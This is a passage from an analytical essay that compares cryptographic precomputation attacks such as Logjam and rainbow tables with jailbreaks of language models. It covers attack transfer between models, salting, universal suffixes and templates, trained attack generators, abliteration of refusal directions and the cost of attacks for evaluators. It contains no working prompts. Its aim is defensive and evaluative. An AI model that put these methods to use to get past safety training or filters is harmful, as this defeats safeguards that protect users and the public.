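It is also unclear whether salted copies would differ enough from each other. Sophos announced that attackers would have to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. Testing this would require salting the same model several times and trying each copy's attacks on the others, but Vörös describes only one salted version of each model. Vörös suspects that salting in effect inverts the refusal direction, so that the old suffixes now push the model towards refusing. A true salt would need a different random change for each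 copy. If every company inverted the same direction instead, they might all end up with the same new weakness, much as if every server had moved to the same new prime.

Vörös tested only suffixes, and the models, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, date from 2023 and are far smaller than current leading models. The article suggests trying larger models and other kinds of jailbreak. Vörös presented the work at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2025, but none of the 14 papers in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, covers salting, so the results rest on Sophos' own article.

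*Snare* (2026) describes a related defence that adds a small, purpose-built set of weights to a model. In tests on three model families, suffixes computed on the original model almost never worked on the altered one, and hardly any computed on the altered model worked on the original. Suffixes computed directly against the altered model failed on it too. At least against this kind of search, the defence is more like a longer prime than a salt, because it also protects the model the attacker computes the suffix against.

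### Why separately trained models fail together

Attacks can also transfer between models that share no weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such models have learned the same fragile patterns from their data. They call a feature of a picture useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. The shape of a cat's ears is useful and fairly robust. A faint texture might be just as useful, but an attacker can reverse it by changing each pixel slightly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and fragile features.

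To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified normal ones well. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that really help to identify cats.

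In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool, even when its design differed from the original network's. At least part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data. If so, two separately trained classifiers share statistical patterns in the pictures they learned from, much as the servers vulnerable to Logjam share a prime, and an attacker can learn those patterns from any similar network.

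The theory does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that fragile features are related to robust ones, so the two kinds are less separate than the theory suggests.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared how 20 open language models represent text internally. The models came from three families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly to it, and measured how much two models' lists overlapped. If two lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in all, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

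They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each, and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. This kind of similarity may therefore be enough for transfer, but it isn't necessary.

This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of three such pairs, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average number of shared entries in lists of 100 rose from about 44 to 59. Jailbreaks transferred better afterwards in all three pairs. This is stronger evidence than the correlation. However, imitation may change other things too, and the rise in transfer did not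 closely follow the rise in similarity during training.

Similarity also can't explain why transfer often works better in one direction, since two models are equally similar whichever comes first. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, a model with weaker refusals, than the other way round. The earlier table of six image classifiers shows the same kind of asymmetry. The strength of the attack is part of the explanation. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of these two models and found that the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. When they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favor a stronger push, the share of prompt and suffix combinations that worked rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, which suggests that the push is a cause of transfer but has only a small effect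 by itself.

### The image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Attacks sometimes fail to transfer where all these theories seem to predict success. Some chatbots accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker with the weights can compute a picture that makes the chatbot answer many kinds of harmful request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of such pictures on more than 40 open models. The pictures always worked on the model they were made for but almost never on another, even when both used the same image encoder or the same language model. A picture computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

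The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models had the same starting weights and one had seen some extra training data, a picture made for the first raised the second's score for harmful yet helpful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the first. Near-complete transfer required an attack on eight models closely related to the target.

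Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image attack may have too many possible inputs to choose from. There are at most about 10^100 suffixes of the usual length, but about 10^1,900,000 images of the size they used. Most images that work may exploit peculiarities of one model.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, in which transfer depends on where the attack enters the model. Suppose one network turns a picture into the internal numbers (3, 1) and uses the first number as its score. A second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and uses the second number, so the two networks always give the same score. If an attacker changes the picture so that the first network has (5, 1), the second has (1, 5), and both scores rise to 5. If the attacker instead adds (2, 0) directly to each network's internal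 numbers, the first network's score still rises to 5, but the second network has (3, 3) and its score stays at 3.

Changes to the input therefore carry over between networks that behave alike, but changes to the internal numbers carry over only if the networks also arrange those numbers alike. Gupta and colleagues calculated that if the second network's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, with 4,096 internal numbers, the effect on the second network is on average about 1.2 percent as large and goes in the wrong direction half the time.

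They argue that a chatbot built around a language model treats text as its input, while a picture acts more like a direct change to its internal numbers. To test this, they computed text suffixes on two such chatbots at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 percent and tended to be higher when the chatbots shared a language model. Image attacks transferred only between chatbots whose internal numbers were arranged very similarly. Treating a picture as an internal change is an analogy, since pixels are an input too, but it fits these results better than a general claim that similar models share weaknesses.

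Huang and colleagues showed that universal perturbations computed on public image encoders damaged several chatbots' captions. Damaging a caption probably requires less control than a jailbreak, because any wrong caption counts as a success.

Salting helps only if it changes how the model responds to the attacker's prompts. If a company rotated all of a model's internal numbers and adjusted the rest of the model to match, its answers would stay the same and every text jailbreak would still work.

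Behavior may therefore be a better guide to what models share than their origins. Helm and colleagues mapped 82 models from 24 providers by their answers, then looked for defenses that would transfer between models. A defense developed for the nearest model on the map reduced successful attacks by 4.1 percent more than one developed for a model from the same provider. They tested the transfer of defenses, not attacks, but the result suggests that having the same provider is a weak sign that two models are alike.

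### Secret weights

Widely used primes are public, but the weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker cannot run a suffix search on those models directly. Some precomputation is still possible. FAR.AI needed only ordinary queries to test its templates, and an attacker can also compute a jailbreak on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high rates of transfer from an open model to closed ones.

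Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests a way to build a better substitute. They trained the imitating models only on the targets' answers to harmless requests, so a provider watching for harmful requests would have noticed nothing. New jailbreaks computed on the imitating models transferred better than those computed on the same models before this training. The targets were open models, so it is unclear how well this works against a commercial model with filters.

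Some information about secret weights can also leak. The 2025 podcast episode *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, from Security Cryptography Whatever, mentions attacks that led OpenAI to turn off some features, and links to a paper about stealing part of a commercial language model. A company that fine-tunes a public base model has less to hide, since Tan and colleagues' attacker needed to know only which base model it was.

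Keeping a model's weights secret makes the first successful attack harder to find, but it does not work like a salt, because the weights are the same for every customer. Once someone finds a working prompt, anyone can reuse it without knowing the weights.

### Patches and permanent copies

The developer of a hosted model can replace its weights or filters for every customer at once. Anthropic, for example, fixed Claude Fable 5 and returned it to service within three weeks. In contrast, each operator had to replace Oakley Group 2 separately, and it was still in wide use 17 years after it entered internet standards.

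Filters are especially easy to replace. Angell and colleagues recommend them over further safety training because developers can inspect and upgrade them without changing the model. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, including filters that read the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the whole system.

A central fix helps only if the developer makes one. New weights alone may not be enough, since the public DeepSeek jailbreak still worked after a change of model.

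Further training weakens some kinds of attack faster than others. Schaeffer and colleagues made a picture for a chatbot that had gone through its training data once, and it raised the score for harmful and helpful answers to about 87.5 percent. After the chatbot had gone through the same data twice more, the score with the picture was only about 40 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent without any attack. The text suffixes in Vörös's experiment lasted better, and about half of them still worked after ordinary fine-tuning.

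A jailbreak, like Logjam's downgrade, has to be carried out while the target is still vulnerable, so old jailbreak prompts for a hosted model lose their value once the developer fixes the model.

Released weights are different because the developer cannot recall them. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it unchanged, run it without filters and use the same jailbreak on it indefinitely. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes how people also edit a model's weights to remove its refusal direction, after which it stops refusing without any special prompt. The paper proposes disguising the direction so that it is harder to find. A developer could do this before releasing a new model, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

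## One-time cost, cost per target and number of targets

A shared prime or model helps an attacker only if the bulk of the attack's computation depends only on that prime or model, and the result can then be used on each new target with little further computation. Logjam meets both conditions, since the sieving and linear algebra need only the prime, and the descent for each key exchange takes about a minute.

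Universal perturbations come close. Computing one requires a sample of pictures as well as the network's weights, so the result could depend on which pictures the attacker picked. In the 2016 experiments the choice made little difference, since the fooling rates were almost the same on new pictures as on the sample.

With jailbreaks, only some of the resource-intensive work depends on the model. Timm and colleagues assembled their building blocks and their 1,500 combinations once for all the models, but had to test the combinations on each model separately. The building blocks work like the number field sieve software in Logjam, which Adrian and colleagues adapted and which can be used for any prime, while the test results are like the database for one prime. If a developer patches a model, the attacker may have to repeat the tests but still has the building blocks.

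Logjam's database of logarithms works without prior testing for every message that uses the prime, and the attacker can check each answer by raising g to the exponent. With a jailbreak, the attacker has to try the prompt on a sample of requests, because nobody can tell in advance which ones it will work on. In Timm and colleagues' cost model, the whole cost of a jailbreak comes from these trials.

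### Four attacks compared

The table compares Mandiant's Net-NTLMv1 tables and the Logjam database with the 2016 perturbations and FAR.AI's jailbreak templates. The one-time costs are in different units because nobody has measured all four attacks the same way. The jailbreak costs are modelled for the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attack | One-time cost | Stored size | Cost per target | Coverage | Kind of stored result |
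|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-NTLMv1 tables | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ DES encryptions | 8.8 TB | About an hour on one graphics card | 99.9 percent of keys | Compressed table of answers |
| Logjam, one 512-bit prime | 89,000 core-hours | 2.5 GB | 70 seconds on a 36-core server | Every exchange that uses the prime | Database for a solver |
| Universal perturbation | Up to 10,000 single-image problems per pass, for several passes | One image | One addition per pixel value | 77.8 to 93.7 percent of images | Finished answer |
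| Jailbreak template | $102 to $581 in queries | One text | One query | At least 75 percent of requests in a domain | Finished answer |

The size of a precomputed result affects how easily attackers can share it. Few people want to keep 8.8 TB of tables for occasional use, so Knecht suggests that a team put one copy on a shared lookup service. Only the 45-minute search needs the tables, so users can do the 12 minutes of computing before it and the 12 minutes of checking after it on their own machines. A jailbreak template needs no such service because anyone can paste it into a message.

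### The same object every time

Unlike Mandiant's tables, a universal perturbation or a jailbreak template holds no information about particular targets. The attacker uses the same object each time, as with a stored hash collision, and its size stays the same however many targets it works on. Sophos' comparison of jailbreaks to rainbow tables is right about the reuse but misleading in this respect.

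Keeping several prompts to increase coverage takes almost no extra storage, but an attacker with five prompts may need up to five queries per request.

Collisions are more dependable than prompts or perturbations. Anyone can confirm a collision with two hash evaluations, but an attacker may lack the knowledge to judge a model's answer. For such an attacker, the cost per target is higher than the cost of a query.

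Universal perturbations and shared jailbreak prompts are also more exposed to defenders than precomputed tables are. Rainbow tables and the Logjam database stay on the attacker's own machine, where a defender never sees them, while a perturbation or prompt has to reach the model and looks the same each time. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes attacks that combine text and images in a fixed layout for this reason, since a developer who recognizes the layout can write a filter for it and the attack cannot adapt.

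### Generators that write a new attack each time

Some researchers have therefore trained models to produce a fresh attack for each input. The attacker still does most of the computation during training, as with a universal perturbation, but stores a generator instead of a fixed attack.

*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes a generator for attacks that make a model confuse one picture with another. The usual method computes a perturbation from scratch for each pair of pictures. The generator learns from many pairs and then produces a perturbation for a new pair directly. An attacker can use this perturbation as it is or as the starting point for an ordinary search. The second use is similar to Logjam, where the stored database reduces the work on each target but does not eliminate it.

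Cui and colleagues did something similar for jailbreaks of models that accept pictures. They trained an attacking model on groups of requests, so that each change had to improve its results in general, not just on one request. During training, it attacked only GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They then used it without further training against Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

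A judge model graded the answers to 1,680 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and grades of 4 or 5 counted as successes. The attack succeeded on 81.0 percent of requests to GPT-4o, 78.9 percent to Gemini and 82.3 percent to Seed. On GPT-4o, four attacks with fixed layouts succeeded on 10 to 14 percent. The best method that searched separately for each request reached 62 percent.

These generators are more like the Logjam database than like a table or a collision. They store no answers, need some computing for each target, and produce different output each time. Aaronson compared the database to a single string of advice that is hard to compute but then helps with every input, which also describes a trained generator. The attacking model's 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB at two bytes each, about 25 times as much as the database.

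The database solves every exchange that uses the prime it was computed for, but no others. The generator fails on about a fifth of requests, but it also works on models that were not used in its training. Its training must have depended on something these models share with GPT-4o, not only on GPT-4o's weights.

### When the preparation pays for itself

Precomputation saves work once the number of targets exceeds P/(C − T), where C is the work needed to break one target from scratch. For Mandiant's tables, P is 2^58.75 encryptions. An exhaustive search for a DES key takes 2^55 encryptions on average, and a lookup takes a tiny fraction of that. Building the tables therefore takes about as much work as 13 average searches, and they save work overall from the 14th key onward.

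The break-even point is a little different when counted in logins. Each login contains two full DES keys that encrypt the same challenge, so one exhaustive search can look for both, and on average it finds the second after trying two thirds of all possible keys. The tables therefore save work from the 11th login. Anyone who downloads them saves work from the first, because Mandiant has already done the precomputation.

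Logjam breaks even sooner. An attacker who wants only one logarithm has to do the sieving and linear algebra anyway, so the preparation is hardly an extra expense, and the saving starts with about the second key exchange. (Adrian and colleagues did sieve more than they had to, which is worthwhile only for someone who expects many targets.)

Universal perturbations need far more targets to make up for the one-time computation. The algorithm in *Universal adversarial perturbations* solves at most one single-image problem per sample picture in each pass. With 10,000 sample pictures, one pass can therefore take as much computation as finding a separate perturbation for each picture. The perturbation for GoogLeNet worked on 78.9 percent of new pictures, so an attacker would have to add it to about 12,700 pictures to fool the network on 10,000 of them.

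A smaller sample reduces both the computation and the share of new pictures fooled. With a sample of 500 pictures, the perturbation fooled more than 30 percent of new ones, so using it on about 1,700 pictures saves at least as much computation as one pass takes. Further passes raise that number, but less than proportionally, because the algorithm skips any picture that the perturbation already fools. If the perturbation fools 80 percent of a 10,000-picture sample, the next pass starts with about 2,000 problems to solve.

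Attacking one picture without a universal perturbation also takes little computation, since Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method computes a single gradient. Few attackers would therefore make a universal perturbation just to save computation, unless they had a very large number of pictures to alter.

The main advantages of a universal perturbation are speed and simplicity. An ordinary attack needs the picture, the weights and time to compute, whereas a universal perturbation only has to be added to the picture, so somebody without the weights can apply it to pictures as they arrive. The 2016 researchers demonstrated theirs on a smartphone.

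Finding a jailbreak suffix takes far more computation than using it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts the arithmetic operations in attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One step of Zou and colleagues' suffix search takes about 330 trillion operations. Trying a finished suffix once, with an answer of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), takes about 7 trillion. A 500-step search therefore takes as many operations as about 24,000 tries.

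The usual way to make one suffix work on many requests is to test each change to it against all of them, which Ben-Tov and colleagues describe as computationally intensive. A search over 25 requests takes about as much computation as 25 separate searches, so the suffix saves work only once it has succeeded on more than 25 new requests. If the attacker also wanted answers to the original 25, and the suffix works on them, it saves work from the first new success.

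A cheaper way is to compute suffixes for single requests and look for the few that also work on many others. By the operation counts above, testing a suffix on all 741 of Ben-Tov and colleagues' requests would add only about 3 percent to the cost of finding it. (The counts are for a larger model than theirs, but the ratio should be similar.)

Training a generator reduces an attacker's total work only if the generator is used on enough requests. For each training request, Cui and colleagues' attacking model wrote a group of attacks on GPT-4o, and a judge model graded the answers. In the tests on GPT-4o, the trained model used two rounds per request, while the two methods that searched separately for each request used three and four. Because the trained model saves only one or two rounds per request, an attacker would probably need many requests before the work saved exceeded the work of training.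 For an attacker with fewer requests, the generator's higher success rate may still justify the training.

FAR.AI did not measure the cost of breaking each request separately, so the exact break-even point for its templates is unknown. A universal jailbreak succeeds on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Spread over 54 successes, the modelled search cost is between $1.89 and $10.76 per success, plus the cost of the queries. The template is cheaper if a separate attack costs more than that.

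### A budget for one target

A system can look safe in a test that gives the attacker too few resources. This is a particular risk if the evaluator bases the limit on a single target while real attackers can reuse the same work against many.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 72 harmful requests and spends up to $5 in queries on each, or $360 in total. An attacker could instead spend the whole $360 on one search for a reusable prompt. That is more than the modelled cost of a universal jailbreak in four of FAR.AI's domains on Grok 4.5 and in two on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who finds no jailbreak at $5 per request therefore can't conclude that the requests are safe from an attacker with $360.

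The gap grows with the number of requests. Suppose a successful answer is worth $5 to the attacker, a query costs two cents, and a reusable prompt works 75 percent of the time. With 1,000 requests, the attacker expects answers worth $3,750 and pays $20 for the queries, so any search that costs less than $3,730 is worthwhile. That amount is 746 times the evaluator's limit for a single request.

Cryptography offers a precedent. Nine in ten vulnerable sites used one of two 512-bit primes, so an attacker could reuse a precomputation of ten core-years against many sites. The primes might still have seemed safe enough for ordinary traffic to anyone who counted all ten core-years against a single connection to one website. According to slides by Fried and colleagues, many people overlooked the difference between the computation needed for the precomputation and for each logarithm until Logjam. Adrian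 and colleagues write that mathematical cryptographers knew about this difference, but that the people building systems seem to have lost sight of it.

Evaluations of language models have only begun to account for attackers' budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that a jailbreak's success depends strongly on the attacker's budget. Many evaluations keep each attack's original settings, so they compare attacks with different budgets. *Fair ASR* instead gives every attack the same number of calls to the target model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute an attack uses at each step.

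Equal budgets make attacks easier to compare, but they don't settle how to count the preparation. One of the attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* picks at random from eight ready-made ways of disguising a request, while another computes a new suffix. Measured per step, the suffix search seems to take a lot of effort and the disguises very little, partly because other people have already invented them. A trained generator can seem to take little effort for the same reason if the budget leaves out its training.

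An evaluator can avoid this by separately reporting the work needed for the search, the work needed for each later use, and the coverage. Readers can then calculate the total for the number of targets that concerns them. A budget for one target is the right test for someone with a single request. But that person may find a prompt someone else has shared, so the relevant number of targets is often the total across everyone who uses the prompt.

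### If the developer blocks the prompt

One objection to this argument is that a jailbreak may not last long enough to justify the cost of finding it. The median modelled cost of a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 is $164. That works out to $16.40 per request if the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten requests, or about 16 cents if it lasts for 1,000.

Replacing a cryptographic key can limit how long an attacker benefits from a one-time computation. In the FREAK attack on RSA, the attacker could use a factored key only until the server generated a new one, typically when it restarted. Adrian and colleagues contrast this with Logjam, where an attacker can use the database precomputed for a prime indefinitely against every server that uses that prime.

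Blocking raises the attacker's average cost, so an evaluator should not assume that a prompt will keep working indefinitely. How much it helps depends on how fast the developer acts. Someone with a working template can send hundreds of requests before anyone notices, and some public prompts have gone unblocked for months.

How much a fix hinders an attacker also depends on how many other jailbreaks the attacker has. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and a filter that recognizes the exact wording of one leaves the other 62 working. A broader fix might stop many of them at once, especially if they rely on the same trick.

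Generators make blocking even harder, because each attack looks different. The developer has to find what the generator's outputs have in common or make the model harder to attack. Cui and colleagues report that their generator remained effective against several representative defences.

### Why a search price is not a minimum

A second objection is that the cost of a search depends on who is searching. FAR.AI's figures show what its own method cost in July 2026, and a better method would cost less. Any calculation based on these figures is therefore uncertain, but it probably overestimates the attacker's cost.

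In Timm and colleagues' calculations, the cost of an attack depends heavily on the method. The median modelled cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro is $3,300 without a short test to discard weak candidates, and $285 with a three-request test on the same candidates. On Grok 4.5, the short test reduces the cost from $925 to $122. The cost also rose roughly in proportion to the number of requests needed to confirm a jailbreak, which ranged from 21 to 441 depending on how sure the attacker wants to be. None of these choices changed the order of the models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the prices.

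Improving the search can also produce attacks that work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the suffix search to favour suffixes with a strong influence on the model's internal state. In some cases the new suffixes worked on up to five times as many requests, with no additional computing. In those cases, an estimate of the computing needed per successful request would have been too high by a similar factor if it were based on the old search.

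Cryptographic estimates fall as well, as those for 1024-bit primes did after 2015. They describe the best method known, not the best one possible.

These estimates are still better supported than estimates of the work needed for a jailbreak. Researchers have been improving the number field sieve in public since about 1990, and a formula predicts roughly how its running time grows with the length of the prime. They can therefore estimate the computation needed to attack primes that nobody has broken. No comparable formula predicts how much work it will take to jailbreak the next model.

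Cryptographers have also proved limits on restricted kinds of attack. The limit for generic algorithms, for example, covers every method that ignores how group elements are written, including methods nobody has invented yet. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much narrower, because it applies only to attackers who draw candidates at random from one collection and test them in a particular way.

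Even in cryptography, a long record of failed attacks does not prove that a system is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that the weaknesses their researchers had found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also described surviving repeated attempts to break a system as the way it becomes trusted. By that standard, there has been little time to establish trust in a model tested a few weeks after its release.

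Cryptographers can allow for some of this uncertainty by adding a margin. Moving from a 1024-bit prime to a 2048-bit one multiplies the estimated work by about a billion, so the longer prime would still be infeasible to attack even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. AI developers can add filters and train models to resist known attacks, but they can't increase the work a jailbreak takes by a chosen factor.
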